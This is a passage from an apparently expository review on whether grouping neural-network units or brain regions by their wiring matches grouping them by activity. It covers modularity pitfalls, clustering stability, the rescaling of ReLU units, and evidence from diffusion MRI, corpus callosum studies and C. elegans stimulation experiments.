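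Even partitions that cut across each other can have similar scores. Suppose one partition has the groups {a,b} and {c,d}, where each letter is a smaller cluster, and another has {a,c} and {b,d}. If all four clusters have the same total degree, the scores differ by only

$$\Delta Q = \frac{(e_{ac}+e_{bd})-(e_{ab}+e_{cd})}{m}$$

where $e_{ac}$ is the number of edges between clusters a and c, and $m$ is the number of edges in the graph. A few edges can decide which partition wins, yet for large clusters of equal size the two agree no better than chance.

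Real networks have this problem too. Good and colleagues sampled partitions of a bacterium's metabolic network, which has 482 nodes and 1,223 edges. To see whether the high-scoring partitions differed only in their small groups, they kept the nine largest groups in each and merged all the others. The average distance between partitions fell by 0.05 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in a random graph with the same degrees. The partitions therefore disagreed about the large groups, which a researcher would most want to interpret. Good and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in most weighted graphs and in dense ones, and the weight graph of an unpruned neural network is both weighted and dense.

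A better search helps, but it doesn't eliminate the alternative groupings. When Lange and colleagues left out either the eigenvector step or the random moves from their search, $Q$ was never higher than with both, and it was often lower.

### Small groups in large graphs

Even a search that finds the highest $Q$ may miss obvious groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, give the example of 30 clusters of five nodes. Every node connects to all the others in its cluster, and single edges join the clusters into a ring. The natural partition has 30 groups and a $Q$ of 0.876. Merging neighbouring clusters in pairs gives 15 groups and a higher $Q$ of 0.888.

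The cause is the term that $Q$ subtracts for chance. Merging groups $i$ and $j$ raises $Q$ whenever

$$e_{ij} > \frac{d_i d_j}{2m}$$

where $d_i$ is the total degree of group $i$. As the graph grows, $m$ grows with it and the right-hand side shrinks, until a single edge between two groups is more than chance would predict. With 20 of the same clusters in the ring, the natural partition would win. Whether two clusters count as one group therefore depends on how many other clusters the graph has, however far away they are.

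This effect, called the resolution limit, can look like a difference between wiring and function. Suppose a network's functional groups are exactly the 30 clusters, but a search on its weight graph returns the 15 pairs. The search splits no cluster, but the adjusted Rand index between the two groupings is only 0.60.

The limit doesn't affect all graphs equally. Good and colleagues show that it disappears if each cluster spreads the same outside weight evenly over all the other clusters. It may therefore affect a pruned weight graph, which has few edges, more than a dense graph of correlations, and comparing the two could produce this kind of mismatch.

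### The number of groups

Methods that need the number of groups in advance don't have this resolution limit, but the researcher has to choose how finely to divide the network. If one method divides 64 units into four groups of 16, and another divides each of those groups into four groups of four, the adjusted Rand index between the two groupings is only 0.28, even though they don't contradict each other.

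*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* reports broadly similar quality scores for 8, 12 and 16 clusters, but such scores can't show whether the same units stay together as the number of clusters changes.

Some methods choose the number of groups through a resolution parameter, $\gamma$, which multiplies the term that $Q$ subtracts for chance. Li and colleagues tried 16 values between 0.5 and 2 with one fixed random seed and kept the partition of attention heads with the highest score. But lowering $\gamma$ raises the score of every partition, because $Q$ then subtracts less. If they compared the scores exactly as their formula defines them, this rule favours the lowest $\gamma$, and therefore a few large groups, regardless of the model.

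### Groups in graphs that have none

Clustering algorithms return groups even when a graph has no real groups. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, studied graphs in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge. A graph with 200 nodes and a 2 per cent chance can typically be divided into seven groups with about 36 edges inside each. If the groups were chosen without looking at the edges, each would have about eight. So many partitions are possible that some fit the chance arrangement of edges very well.

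By their formula, the $Q$ of this partition is about 0.49. Fortunato and Barthélemy write that a value above 0.3 or 0.4 is usually a clear sign of modules, but they warn that $Q$ means little without a comparison with random graphs. The problem is worst for sparse graphs. *Universal lower bound for community structure of sparse graphs* (2023) notes that random graphs are likely to have high modularity as long as their average degree stays bounded. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025) write in *Modularity and random graphs* that modularity is still central to the most popular methods for finding communities.

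Dense random graphs have lower modularity, but an algorithm will still divide them. *When are networks truly modular?* reports that they tend to split into only a few large communities. Lange and colleagues also found few groups in the networks trained on handwritten digits, usually between two and six in a layer of 64 units. Training hardly changed this number, which they suggest reflects the dataset. It might also partly reflect how a search for high $Q$ divides any dense table of similarities.

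If a network has no clear groups, a weight partition and a functional partition may fit different chance patterns. They will then disagree, but the disagreement isn't evidence about how wiring relates to function. Comparing each graph with randomized versions of itself, as Filan and colleagues did by shuffling weights, is a necessary first check.

Comparing the $Q$ of a weight graph directly with the $Q$ of a correlation graph does not reliably show which is more cleanly divided, because $Q$ also depends on the number of groups. Four completely separate groups of equal size have a $Q$ of 0.75, and 20 have a $Q$ of 0.95, although both graphs are divided as cleanly as possible.

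### Comparing a method with itself

Researchers can measure how much disagreement the procedure produces by running each method several times:

1. Cluster the weight graph repeatedly with different random seeds, and compute the adjusted Rand index between the runs.
2. Do the same with the functional graph, and also recompute its similarities from different samples of inputs.
3. Compute the index between each weight partition and each functional partition, with the same number of groups in both where possible.
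4. Compare the agreement between methods with the agreement within each method.

Randomness in the clustering can make even repeated runs of one method disagree, so the agreement score between the two methods should be compared with the score between repeated runs of each. If repeated runs of each method score 0.95, randomness can't explain a score of 0.2 between the methods. But a score of 0.4 between the methods is no evidence of a difference if repeated runs of each also score only 0.4.

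The ring of 30 clusters shows how misleading a single comparison can be. There are two equally good ways to merge neighbours in pairs, because cluster 1 can join either cluster 2 or cluster 30. The method's two best partitions are less similar to each other (adjusted Rand index 0.41) than either is to the true clusters (0.60).

Grouping units by their weights uses no inputs, so there are none to resample, but adding a little noise to the weights gives a similar check. Retraining the network would not work as a check, because unit 5 in one network has no particular relation to unit 5 in another.

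In the weakly regularized networks that Lange and colleagues trained, even the response-based partitions agreed little with one another. Their disagreement with the effect-based partitions is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference between the two kinds of partition than the same disagreement under strong regularization.

When repeated runs differ, researchers can combine them by counting how often each pair of units ends up in the same group, then clustering the units again using these counts as similarities. *Modularity maximization as a flexible and generic framework* (2021), a guide for research on brain networks, describes this approach, known as consensus clustering. Consensus clustering removes some of the randomness, but not errors that occur in every run, such as when a method always merges small groups.

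### What the weights determine in a linear layer

Once the procedure has been ruled out, the remaining disagreement comes from what the methods measure. The differences are easiest to see in a network without ReLUs or biases, where the hidden units and outputs are

$$h = Wx, \qquad y = Vh$$

Row $i$ of $W$ contains the incoming weights of unit $i$, and column $i$ of $V$ contains its outgoing weights.

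The covariance formula given earlier for pairs of neurons in T5 applies here too. For the whole layer, with $\Sigma$ as the covariance matrix of the inputs, it becomes

$$\text{Cov}(h) = W\Sigma W^{\top}$$

For effects, the derivative of output $q$ with respect to unit $i$ is simply the weight $V_{qi}$. Multiplying the derivatives for two units and adding over the outputs gives

$$\sum_q V_{qi}V_{qj} = (V^{\top}V)_{ij}$$

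Response similarity depends on the incoming weights and the data, while effect similarity depends only on the outgoing weights. Both measures add up the products before taking absolute values. The weight graph uses $|W|$ and $|V|$, so it discards the signs before anything is added.

None of the three determines either of the others, as a few simple changes to the network or its inputs show.

| Change | Response similarity | Effect similarity | Weight graph |
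|---|---|---|---|
| Use inputs with different correlations | Changes | Same | Same |
| Replace the outgoing weights | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Reverse the signs of some weights | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Rotate the incoming weights | Same | Same | Changes |

For the last row, suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Two units with incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are then uncorrelated, and so are two units with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). But in the weight graph, the first two units share no inputs, while the second two each have strong edges to both inputs.

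The weights do limit which units can have correlated responses. If two units have no inputs in common and the inputs are uncorrelated, the units' responses can't be correlated, so missing connections are more informative than strong ones.

#### Training can bring them together

The fact that these quantities can differ doesn't mean that training will make them differ. Suppose training follows the slope of the loss in very small steps, and let $G$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $VW$. Then $W$ changes at the rate $-V^{\top}G$ and $V$ at the rate $-GW^{\top}$, so

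$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(WW^{\top}\right) = -\left(V^{\top}GW^{\top} + WG^{\top}V\right) = \frac{d}{dt}\left(V^{\top}V\right)$$

The difference between $WW^{\top}$ and $V^{\top}V$ stays constant during training, so if all the weights start close to zero, the two matrices stay almost equal. If the inputs are also uncorrelated and have equal variance, grouping units by response and grouping them by effect would give the same result. Training from such small weights could not produce the four-unit network, in which the two matrices are very different.

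Ordinary training starts from larger random weights and takes larger steps than assumed in the argument, and real inputs are correlated. With ReLUs, the argument holds only for pairs of units that are active on the same inputs. Still, it may help explain why training slightly increased the agreement between response and effect in the digit networks.

### What ReLUs add

A ReLU makes similarity depend on when units are active as well as on their weights. In the earlier network that computed an absolute value, two units have incoming weights of 1 and −1 from the same input. Without ReLUs, one unit is always the negative of the other, so their correlation is −1. With ReLUs, they are never active together, and their correlation is −0.6 if the input is spread evenly between −1 and 1.

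Input sensitivity changes even more, falling to zero, because it counts only inputs on which both units are active. Two response measures that would give the same result in the linear case now give different results about whether the units are alike. Correlating the totals before the ReLU, as *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* does, would still show a perfect relationship.

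Biases matter for the same reason, although the weight graphs leave them out. If an input $x$ is always between 0 and 4, a unit that computes ReLU$(x)$ is nearly always active and one that computes ReLU$(x-5)$ never is, even though their incoming weights are identical.

An early unit's outgoing weights alone don't determine its effect on the output. The effect also depends on the data, because the unit can influence the output only through later units, and each input switches on a different set of them.

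### Rescaling

ReLU networks also have the freedom to rescale units that made the weight graph of the four-unit network ambiguous. If we multiply all the incoming weights by $c$ and divide all the outgoing weights by $c$, the outputs stay the same, but the normalized cuts become

$$\text{response partition: } \frac{1}{1+c^2}, \qquad \text{effect partition: } \frac{c^2}{1+c^2}$$

Setting $c$ to 2 or 1/2 gives the scores of 0.2 and 0.8 found earlier. By making $c$ large or small enough, we can bring the score of either partition as close to zero as we like. No experiment on the network's behaviour could determine which value of $c$ is right.

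Some published methods remove this ambiguity, but the main measurements of clusterability don't.

| Method | Does rescaling single units affect the result? |
|---|---|
| Filan and colleagues, networks trained to be clusterable | No, but the choice of norm does |
| Filan and colleagues, all other networks | Yes |
| *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* | Yes, although rescaling all weights together has no effect |
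| *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, weight graph | Yes |
| Lange and colleagues, unnormalized measures | Yes |
| Lange and colleagues, normalized measures | No |
| Li and colleagues, connections between heads | No, for rescaling between a head's value and output weights |

Two of these studies correct for batch normalization in convolutional networks, which accounts for the scaling that the network applies to each channel. Even with this correction, doubling a channel's learned scale factor and shift while halving the next layer's weights from that channel changes the graph without changing the network's outputs.

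A fairer rule would scale each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have the same norm. A penalty on squared weights already pushes networks toward this balance, because the balanced version of a unit has the smallest sum of squares of all its rescaled versions. In the four-unit network, this rule makes the two partitions tie again, which seems right because nothing in the network favours either one.

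### Mismatches that better measures can remove

Rescaling is one of several causes of disagreement that researchers can remove by measuring more carefully. Another is cancellation between positive and negative weights. Suppose one unit computes $x_1 + x_2$ and another computes $x_1 - x_2$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the units' responses are uncorrelated, but a weight graph that ignores signs gives the units identical edges. Computing $W\Sigma W^{\top}$ removes this mismatch because it keeps the signs until after the products are added.

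When researchers compare links one by one, indirect paths can make two units look related in function but unconnected. If unit B copies unit A, and unit C copies B, then A and C have a correlation of 1 but no edge between them. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products gives a measure of total influence that includes such pairs. Clustering is less affected by indirect paths, because a normalized cut can keep A and C in the same group through their connections to B.

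Strong weights can also be misleading when units are rarely active. For example, if two units both have an activation of 1 when active, one with an outgoing weight of 10 that is active on only one input in 1,000 contributes an average of 0.01 to the next layer. One with a weight of 1 that is active on half of all inputs contributes an average of 0.5, which is 50 times as much despite the smaller weight. Li and colleagues' measure of the connections between attention heads has the same limitation, and they suggest adding information about activations to it.

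Multiplying each weight by the unit's average activation would correct the example, but the partition would no longer depend on the weights alone, so it would be a weaker test of whether wiring predicts function. Averages also understate the effect of units that matter a great deal on a few inputs. For those units, it is better to measure effects on the inputs that activate them.

Redundancy mainly distorts effect-based groupings. As described earlier, ablating one unit at a time misses units that can stand in for each other, and measures based on derivatives can miss them too. Suppose two units both have an activation of 1 whenever a signal is present, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Slightly changing either activation then leaves the output at 1, so both units look useless, even though they have identical weights and responses. Their effect on the output appears only when both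 are ablated together.

### Mismatches that belong to the network

Common input is harder to classify, because whether to remove it depends on the question. Suppose two units in the same layer have no connection between them, but each receives a shared signal with a variance of 1 and a private signal with a variance of 0.25. Their correlation is 0.8, and subtracting the shared signal reduces it to zero. That helps someone who wants to know which units communicate, but it removes the similarity that someone grouping units by response wants to find. The experts that ran on the same tokens, with slightly similar gates but apparently unrelated computing weights, may be another example.

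Li and colleagues consider common input the main distortion in transformers. Their correction for it can create artificial negative correlations, so they set all negative correlations to zero before clustering. The correction removes one source of disagreement between studies, but this step adds another, because two heads that take turns being active then count as unrelated, whereas they would count as similar under the absolute values that Lange and colleagues use.

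A response-based partition also depends on the dataset, and no refinement of the method will change that. In the four-unit network, let the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ be $\rho$, with equal variances. Units 1 and 2 still have a correlation of 1 with each other, but each now has a correlation of $\rho$ with units 3 and 4. For positive $\rho$, the modularity of the response partition is

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+2\rho} - \frac{1}{2}$$

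The division's $Q$ falls from 0.5 for independent inputs to zero when $\rho = 0.5$. Above that value, putting all four units in one group scores higher, so a search for the highest $Q$ would not divide them. The weights and each unit's effect on the outputs stay the same throughout. To reveal this dependence, a researcher would have to repeat the analysis on a different kind of data, because resampling inputs from the same dataset would not show it.

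The last cause is that a partition puts each unit in only one group, while a unit may have several functions. Suppose unit A feeds $y_1$, unit B feeds $y_2$, and unit S feeds both, all with weights of 1. On the normalized measure of output sensitivity, S has a similarity of 0.71 with each of A and B, while A and B have a similarity of zero. The two-group partitions {A,S},{B} and {A},{B,S} are therefore equally good. If two methods choose differently, the adjusted Rand index between their groupings will be −0.5, although each grouping reflects a real similarity.

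Allowing groups to overlap solves this problem. Lange and colleagues include partial membership in their definition of a partition because it gave the highest $Q$ in some cases they found, although they assigned each unit to one group in their experiments. But overlapping groups are still made up of single units, so they won't isolate a function that the network carries in a combination of many units' activities.

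## Structural and functional connectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists compared wiring with activity years before anyone did so for trained networks. They call the physical links between parts of a brain structural connectivity, and they call the statistical dependence between those parts' activities functional connectivity. Li and colleagues borrowed both terms for their analysis of attention heads. Despite its name, functional connectivity measures how the parts respond rather than what effect they have.

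### How researchers measure the two

In living people, researchers map the brain's wiring with diffusion MRI, a scan that measures the directions in which water moves. Water moves more easily along a bundle of nerve fibres than across it. A program traces a path from a point in the white matter, where the long fibres run, by taking small steps in the main direction of water movement until it reaches the grey matter, where the cell bodies are. Researchers usually use the number of paths between two regions as the strength of their connection.

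These paths are reconstructions that depend on rules the researcher sets. In *A novel brain partition highlights the modular skeleton*, Diez, Bonifazi and colleagues (2015) ended a path if it turned by more than 35 degrees between one voxel (a small cube of the scan) and the next. In *Structural and Functional Rich Club Organization of the Brain*, Grayson, Ray and colleagues (2014) allowed turns of up to 60 degrees. The program can also fail to follow a small bundle where that bundle crosses a larger one.

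Long connections are the hardest to trace because each step can introduce an error. If each step had a 99 per cent chance of being right, a path of 100 steps would be right only 37 per cent of the time. In *Benchmarking overlapping community detection methods for applications in human connectomics*, Bryant, Jha and colleagues (2026) had scans of 973 people but still left out every connection between the two halves of the brain because they considered the reconstructions too unreliable.

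Diffusion MRI doesn't show which way signals travel along a fibre, or whether they excite or suppress the cells at the far end. Researchers can also choose between different measures of a connection's strength. *Predicting MEG resting-state functional connectivity from microstructural information* (2021), a study of magnetic recordings from the brain, found that different measures gave "very different pictures" of the wiring and of its relationship to activity.

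Researchers can map connections more exactly in small animals and small blocks of tissue. They cut the tissue into very thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope, and trace each neuron and its synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals. But Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* that even a complete map of synapses can leave a connection's strength and sign (whether it excites or suppresses) ambiguous. For example, some neurons release both exciting and suppressing chemicals.

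Researchers usually measure human functional connectivity with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen. Active neurons change the oxygen level around them, so the signal reflects their activity indirectly and slowly. Researchers average the signal within each region and correlate the regions' average signals over several minutes, often while the person lies still with no task (the resting state). A single voxel contains about a million neurons, according to *Network neuroscience and the connectomics revolution* (Betzel, 2020), so the correlations are between the activity of very large populations.

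Breathing, blood vessels and head movements can create correlations that don't come from neurons. Grayson and colleagues discarded data from every moment when the head moved more than 0.2 millimetres. This excluded six of 15 children and two of 14 adults, and removed about a third of the recording from the remaining children. Even without this noise, the signals would contain correlations from shared input.

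Some measurement errors inflate the agreement between structure and function. Tracing programs find short connections more easily than long ones, and blurring in functional scans makes neighbouring regions look alike, so nearby regions seem both strongly connected and strongly correlated. Grayson and colleagues therefore removed all links between regions that share a border.

### How well wiring predicts correlations

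In the best-known comparison, *Predicting human resting-state functional connectivity from structural connectivity* (2009), Honey, Sporns and colleagues studied only five healthy men. They divided each man's cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) into 998 small regions, mapped the connections with diffusion MRI, and recorded resting activity on two separate days. They then correlated the strength of structural connectivity with functional connectivity across all pairs of regions, and repeated the comparison after averaging the small regions into 66 large ones.

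| Pairs of regions included | 66 large regions | 998 small regions |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Only pairs with a consistent connection | 0.82 | 0.53 |

In the same scans, the correlation between structural and functional connectivity is 0.82 or 0.36, depending on how finely we divide the cortex and whether we count unconnected pairs of regions. Structure therefore accounts for between 13 and 67 per cent of the variation in functional connectivity. Honey and colleagues attribute the lower correlations for small regions partly to anatomical differences between people, which make averaging less effective at removing noise.

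Strongly connected brain regions usually have strongly correlated activity, but a strong correlation is poor evidence that two regions are connected. Honey and colleagues tried to identify connected pairs of regions by choosing those whose correlation exceeded a threshold. When the threshold was low enough to find 80 per cent of the connected pairs, more than 40 per cent of the unconnected pairs also passed. There are about 3,000 unconnected pairs for every 100 connected ones, so more than 1,200 unconnected pairs pass for every 80 connected pairs. Only about 6 per cent of the pairs chosen this way are actually connected.

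A simulation suggests that scanning errors don't fully explain this. Honey and colleagues modelled 998 interacting populations of neurons, with connection strengths taken from one participant's map, and computed the blood-oxygen signals they would produce. They knew every connection in the model exactly, and there was no head movement or breathing. At the threshold that found 80 per cent of the connections, still only about 28 per cent of the pairs identified as connected really were.

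Indirect paths explain some of these correlations. For pairs of regions joined only through an intermediate region, Honey and colleagues multiplied the two connection strengths along each two-step path and added up the products. The totals had a correlation of 0.29 with functional connectivity, so they account for only about 8 per cent of its variation among those pairs. The model also left out the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that sends signals to much of the cortex and could cause unconnected regions to be active at the same time. Betzel reports that simple measures of how easily signals could travel between two regions tend to predict functional connectivity better than detailed simulations like this one.

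Distance could confound the comparison, since both kinds of connectivity weaken as regions get further apart. But after Honey and colleagues removed the part of functional connectivity that fibre length could predict, the remainder still correlated with structure at 0.47 for the large regions. Among connected pairs, the only ones with a known fibre length, structure alone explained about 67 per cent of the variation in functional connectivity for large regions and 28 per cent for small ones. Adding distance raised these figures to 69 and 30 per cent, so it seems to improve the prediction very little.

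Functional connectivity varies considerably over time. Two scans of the same man on different days gave values that correlated at between 0.38 and 0.69. If we treat the differences between scans as random error, even a perfect predictor of a man's typical connectivity could correlate with a single scan at no more than about 0.62 to 0.83, the square roots of these correlations. Some of the mismatch between structure and function therefore comes from variation in functional connectivity. Measurement error doesn't explain all of this variation, because two consecutive eight-minute stretches of the simulation correlated at only 0.69 to 0.80, although its connections never changed.

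#### Differences across the cortex

The match between wiring and activity also varies from region to region. The simulation reproduced real correlations best along the midline of the brain, particularly towards the back. It did poorly for the side of the parietal lobe, which belongs to the same functional network as the midline regions (the default mode network, whose parts are active together at rest). Dye-tracing studies in monkeys have found connections between these areas, but the diffusion scans showed only weak ones, probably because the fibres run across a larger bundle. The apparent lack of structure behind this functional link is therefore probably a failure of the scan to detect the connection. Honey and colleagues caution that because measurement quality varies between regions, regional differences in coupling are hard to interpret.

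### Brains without a corpus callosum

The corpus callosum is the largest fibre bundle in the brain and the main link between its two hemispheres. Matching regions on the left and right have some of the strongest correlations in resting activity, so a brain without this bundle is a good test of whether these correlations depend on it.

Some people are born without a corpus callosum. Tyszka, Kennedy and colleagues (2011), in *Intact Bilateral Resting-State Networks in the Absence of the Corpus Callosum*, scanned eight such adults with normal intelligence and eight matched controls for five minutes each. They found no significant difference between the groups in the correlation between matching left and right regions for any of 48 pairs. They also separated the recordings into networks of regions with a common pattern of activity. This gave 20 networks in the adults without a callosum, 17 of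 which matched a network in the controls one to one.

These results show that strong correlations between the hemispheres don't require the callosum, but eight people per group is too few to rule out sizeable differences from normal. Three pairs of regions at the back of the brain were less correlated in the adults without a callosum, by more than 1.2 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but none of these differences remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The two groups' networks were also less similar to each other (0.40 on a measure of overall similarity) than healthy people's networks were between two sessions in earlier work (0.58).

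Other studies did find weaker functional connectivity. *Functional Integration Between the Two Brain Hemispheres* (2020), a review of this research, describes one in which people without a complete callosum had much weaker links between the hemispheres in several regions, including the posterior cingulate cortex on the midline. *The Role of Corpus Callosum Development in Functional Connectivity and Cognitive Processing* (2012) used magnetic recordings, which track much faster activity than blood-oxygen measurements can. It found weaker synchronization at 8 to 12 cycles per second, both between and within the hemispheres, but no significant difference at higher frequencies.

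The relative timing of activity in two brain regions can change even when the strength of their correlation doesn't. *Dynamic Interhemispheric Desynchronization in Marmosets and Humans* (2020) reports normal correlation strengths in three marmosets and ten people with disorders of the corpus callosum. But in the six people whose corpus callosum was underdeveloped rather than absent, activity in the sensory regions of one hemisphere lagged 1.6 seconds behind activity in those of the other.

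#### Cutting the callosum in adults and children

Surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Roland, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *On the role of the corpus callosum in interhemispheric functional connectivity*, scanned 22 patients before and after this operation, which cut the whole callosum in 16 of them and part of it in six. Comparing the same patients before and after surgery is a stronger test of cause and effect than comparing different groups.

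After a complete section, correlations between the hemispheres fell sharply, while those within each hemisphere stayed the same or rose slightly. The average correlation between mirror-image points dropped by 1.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 after a partial section. Three patients returned for scans two to seven years after surgery, and their correlations between hemispheres showed no sign of recovery.

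Correlations between left and right fell almost to zero in the association areas of the frontal and parietal lobes, which combine information from several senses, but the primary areas for vision, touch and movement kept some of their correlation. This fits the anatomy, because the callosum has few fibres between the two primary visual areas, and the thalamus connects most strongly to primary areas. A shared signal from the thalamus could keep the two sides correlated. The frontal lobes lost less correlation after partial surgery than after complete surgery, even though surgeons cut the frontal fibres in both. Signals may have taken an indirect route through the fibres at the back, which partial surgery spared.

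Recent work suggests that very few fibres may be enough for such a detour. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir et al., 2025) reports widespread correlations between the hemispheres in adults with only one centimetre of the callosum left, but severe disruptions in patients whose callosum had been completely cut. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf et al., 2025) describes one patient who kept a small piece at the back. In tests that present information to one hemisphere at a time, he performed as if his callosum were whole. Similarly, the two modules in Béna and Goodman's recurrent networks specialised strongly only when almost no connections remained between them.

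This conflicts somewhat with a 2017 study by Roland and colleagues, who found that correlations between the left and right movement areas fell about as much after a partial section as after a complete one. They scanned patients the day after surgery, so slow adjustment could partly explain the difference, although in the one partial-section patient they scanned again later, the correlations had not recovered after two years.

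Timing probably explains much of the difference between people born without a callosum and people who lose it, because a developing brain can grow other routes between the hemispheres. Roland and colleagues cite diffusion scans that show extra fibres through two smaller bridges between the hemispheres in people born without a callosum. If the brain did grow these routes, similar functional networks developed on different wiring that still joins the hemispheres.

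### Do structural and functional communities match?

These comparisons all concern links, but to compare partitions we have to group the same regions twice, once by their fibres and once by their activity. Hagmann, Cammoun and colleagues (2008), in *Mapping the Structural Core of Human Cerebral Cortex*, found several structural modules in the frontal and temporal lobes, along with a core of highly connected regions near the midline that links the major modules. Grayson and colleagues clustered both the structural and functional networks over the same 219 regions. The most connected regions lay in similar places in both networks. However, the functional network was more clearly divided into separate systems, while the structural hubs had connections across all the major systems.

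The functional groups seem to correspond to something real. Betzel describes two studies that clustered resting activity and found groups whose boundaries matched the areas that become active together during tasks. This compares one measure of activity with another, so it doesn't show whether the groups match the fibre connections.

Diez and colleagues looked for a single partition of the brain that fit both structure and function. They scanned 12 people and divided the whole brain into 2,514 small regions, just over half of them below the cortex. Across individual links, structure and function correlated at only about 0.2. They suspected that groups of regions would match much better than single links.

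Their method has four steps.

1. Build a tree from the functional data by repeatedly merging the regions or groups with the most similar patterns of correlation.
2. Cut the tree at different heights to get partitions with anything from one to 100 groups.
3. For each partition, compute the modularity $Q$ of the functional network and of the structural network.
4. Within each group, keep only the links above a threshold in each network and measure how many the two networks have in common.

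The last step uses the Sørensen index. If $F$ is the set of functional links that pass the threshold in a group, and $S$ the set of structural links, then

$$L = \frac{2\,|F \cap S|}{|F| + |S|}$$

This is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have no link in common. The cross-modularity score rises with the average of $L$ over the groups and with each of the two values of $Q$. It was highest for 20 groups but nearly as high for any number from 10 to 30. Using more groups makes the two sets of links within each group more similar but lowers the modularity, and these effects roughly cancel.

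Diez and colleagues also built a tree from the structural data and applied its partitions to the functional network. The scores were about 4 per cent lower, so they preferred the functional tree. Scans from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection, gave a very similar partition.

This is good evidence that one partition can describe both networks reasonably well, but it doesn't show that partitions made separately for each network would agree. For example, suppose a brain has four equal clusters of regions, a, b, c and d, and the two networks have the same links inside the clusters, which make up 60 per cent of each network's total. In the structural network, half of the remaining 40 per cent joins a to b and half joins c to d. In the functional network, half joins a to c and half joins b to d.

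| Partition | Structural $Q$ | Functional $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| {a,b},{c,d} | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| {a,c},{b,d} | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| {a},{b},{c},{d} | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The first row is the best structural partition and the second is the best functional partition. Each splits the other's groups, as in the earlier example of nearly equal scores. But the third partition has the best combined score, whether we average the two values of $Q$ or multiply them, and its groups have identical links in both networks. A search for a common partition would return this third one and indicate an excellent match.

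Other parts of Diez and colleagues' procedure also favour agreement. They chose the thresholds for each group to make $L$ as large as possible. They searched only partitions from the two trees, and in the main text they report no adjusted Rand index or similar score between the best structural partition and the best functional one. Random partitions into compact groups of neighbouring areas would be a useful baseline, because any such partition will do fairly well on two networks whose links both weaken with distance. But compactness can't fully explain the agreement, because at least seven of the 20 groups consist of widely separated areas.

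#### Scores for separate partitions

Tanner, Faskowitz and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-modal, asymmetric, weighted, and signed description of anatomical connectivity*, do compute the adjusted Rand index between structural groups and standard functional systems. They describe the match between structural and functional modules as "inexact" and tried to improve it by changing the strengths of the connections. Using scans of 95 people, they kept the map of which regions connect but replaced the fibre counts with weights that predict activity. If $y_i(t)$ is the activity of region $i$ at time $t$, and $\Gamma_i$ is the set of regions connected to it, the model is

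$$y_i(t) = \sum_{j \in \Gamma_i} W_{ji}\,y_j(t-1) + c_i$$

Ordinary linear regression gives the weights $W_{ji}$ and the constant $c_i$. Unlike fibre counts, these weights can be negative, and they can differ between the two directions of a connection.

The groups made with the new weights matched the functional systems better, whether those systems were defined coarsely or finely. This suggests that part of the usual mismatch comes from treating fibre counts as connection strengths. But the new weights are derived from activity, so the comparison is no longer between wiring and function. The significance tests compare 1,000 runs of the Louvain algorithm on one matrix with 1,000 runs on another. They show that the difference is larger than the algorithm's random variation, but they don't show that it would hold in another group of people.

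Groups based on fibre counts tended to stay within one hemisphere, while those based on the new weights tended to span both, as functional systems do. Some of this difference must arise because fibres are hard to trace across the middle of the brain.

Forcing each region into one group may also hide some agreement, as it can for units with several functions. Bryant and colleagues tested 22 versions of algorithms that allow groups to overlap, using artificial networks with known groups and brain-like properties. The best version divided the right half of the cortex into seven groups, with 15 regions in more than one. These shared regions were mostly association areas, far from direct sensory input. The researchers also found that the further regions were from sensory input, the more groups their links spread across. This pattern disappeared when they used a method without overlap.

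### Wiring and signals between single neurons

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* allows a much more exact comparison, because biologists have mapped its synapses neuron by neuron. Randi and colleagues activated single neurons in the worm's head with a laser, one every 30 seconds, and recorded the other neurons' responses using a protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

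Activating one neuron and recording another's response is a functional measurement that shows cause and effect, so shared input can't produce a false link as it can in a resting correlation. It resembles an effect-based measure in an artificial network, except that it measures the effect on other neurons rather than on the output.

Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, met the strict standard for a functional connection. A second test identified pairs that reliably did not respond, and many pairs met neither criterion. Neurons with a direct synapse were more likely to have a functional connection than neurons without one, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps between two neurons increased. But a large fraction of directly wired pairs reliably did not respond.

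Since a signal can travel along many paths, Randi and colleagues also compared the responses with a simulation of the whole network. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses and inferred its sign from gene activity. Pairs with a larger predicted response tended to have a larger real one. But $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, was below zero, so the predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair.

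Randi and colleagues next fitted the simulation's connection strengths and signs to the measured responses, allowing connections only where the map has them. The predictions improved but remained poor, so wrong strengths and signs were only part of the problem. Either something outside the map also contributed to the responses, or the simulation's other assumptions were wrong.

One factor missing from the wiring map is signalling outside synapses. Neurons also release chemicals called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that can't release these chemicals normally. The mutants had fewer functional connections, and their responses fitted the wiring better than those of ordinary worms, although still poorly. Because the mutations disrupted the unmapped signals directly,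 this is unusually direct evidence that those signals cause part of the mismatch between wiring and function.

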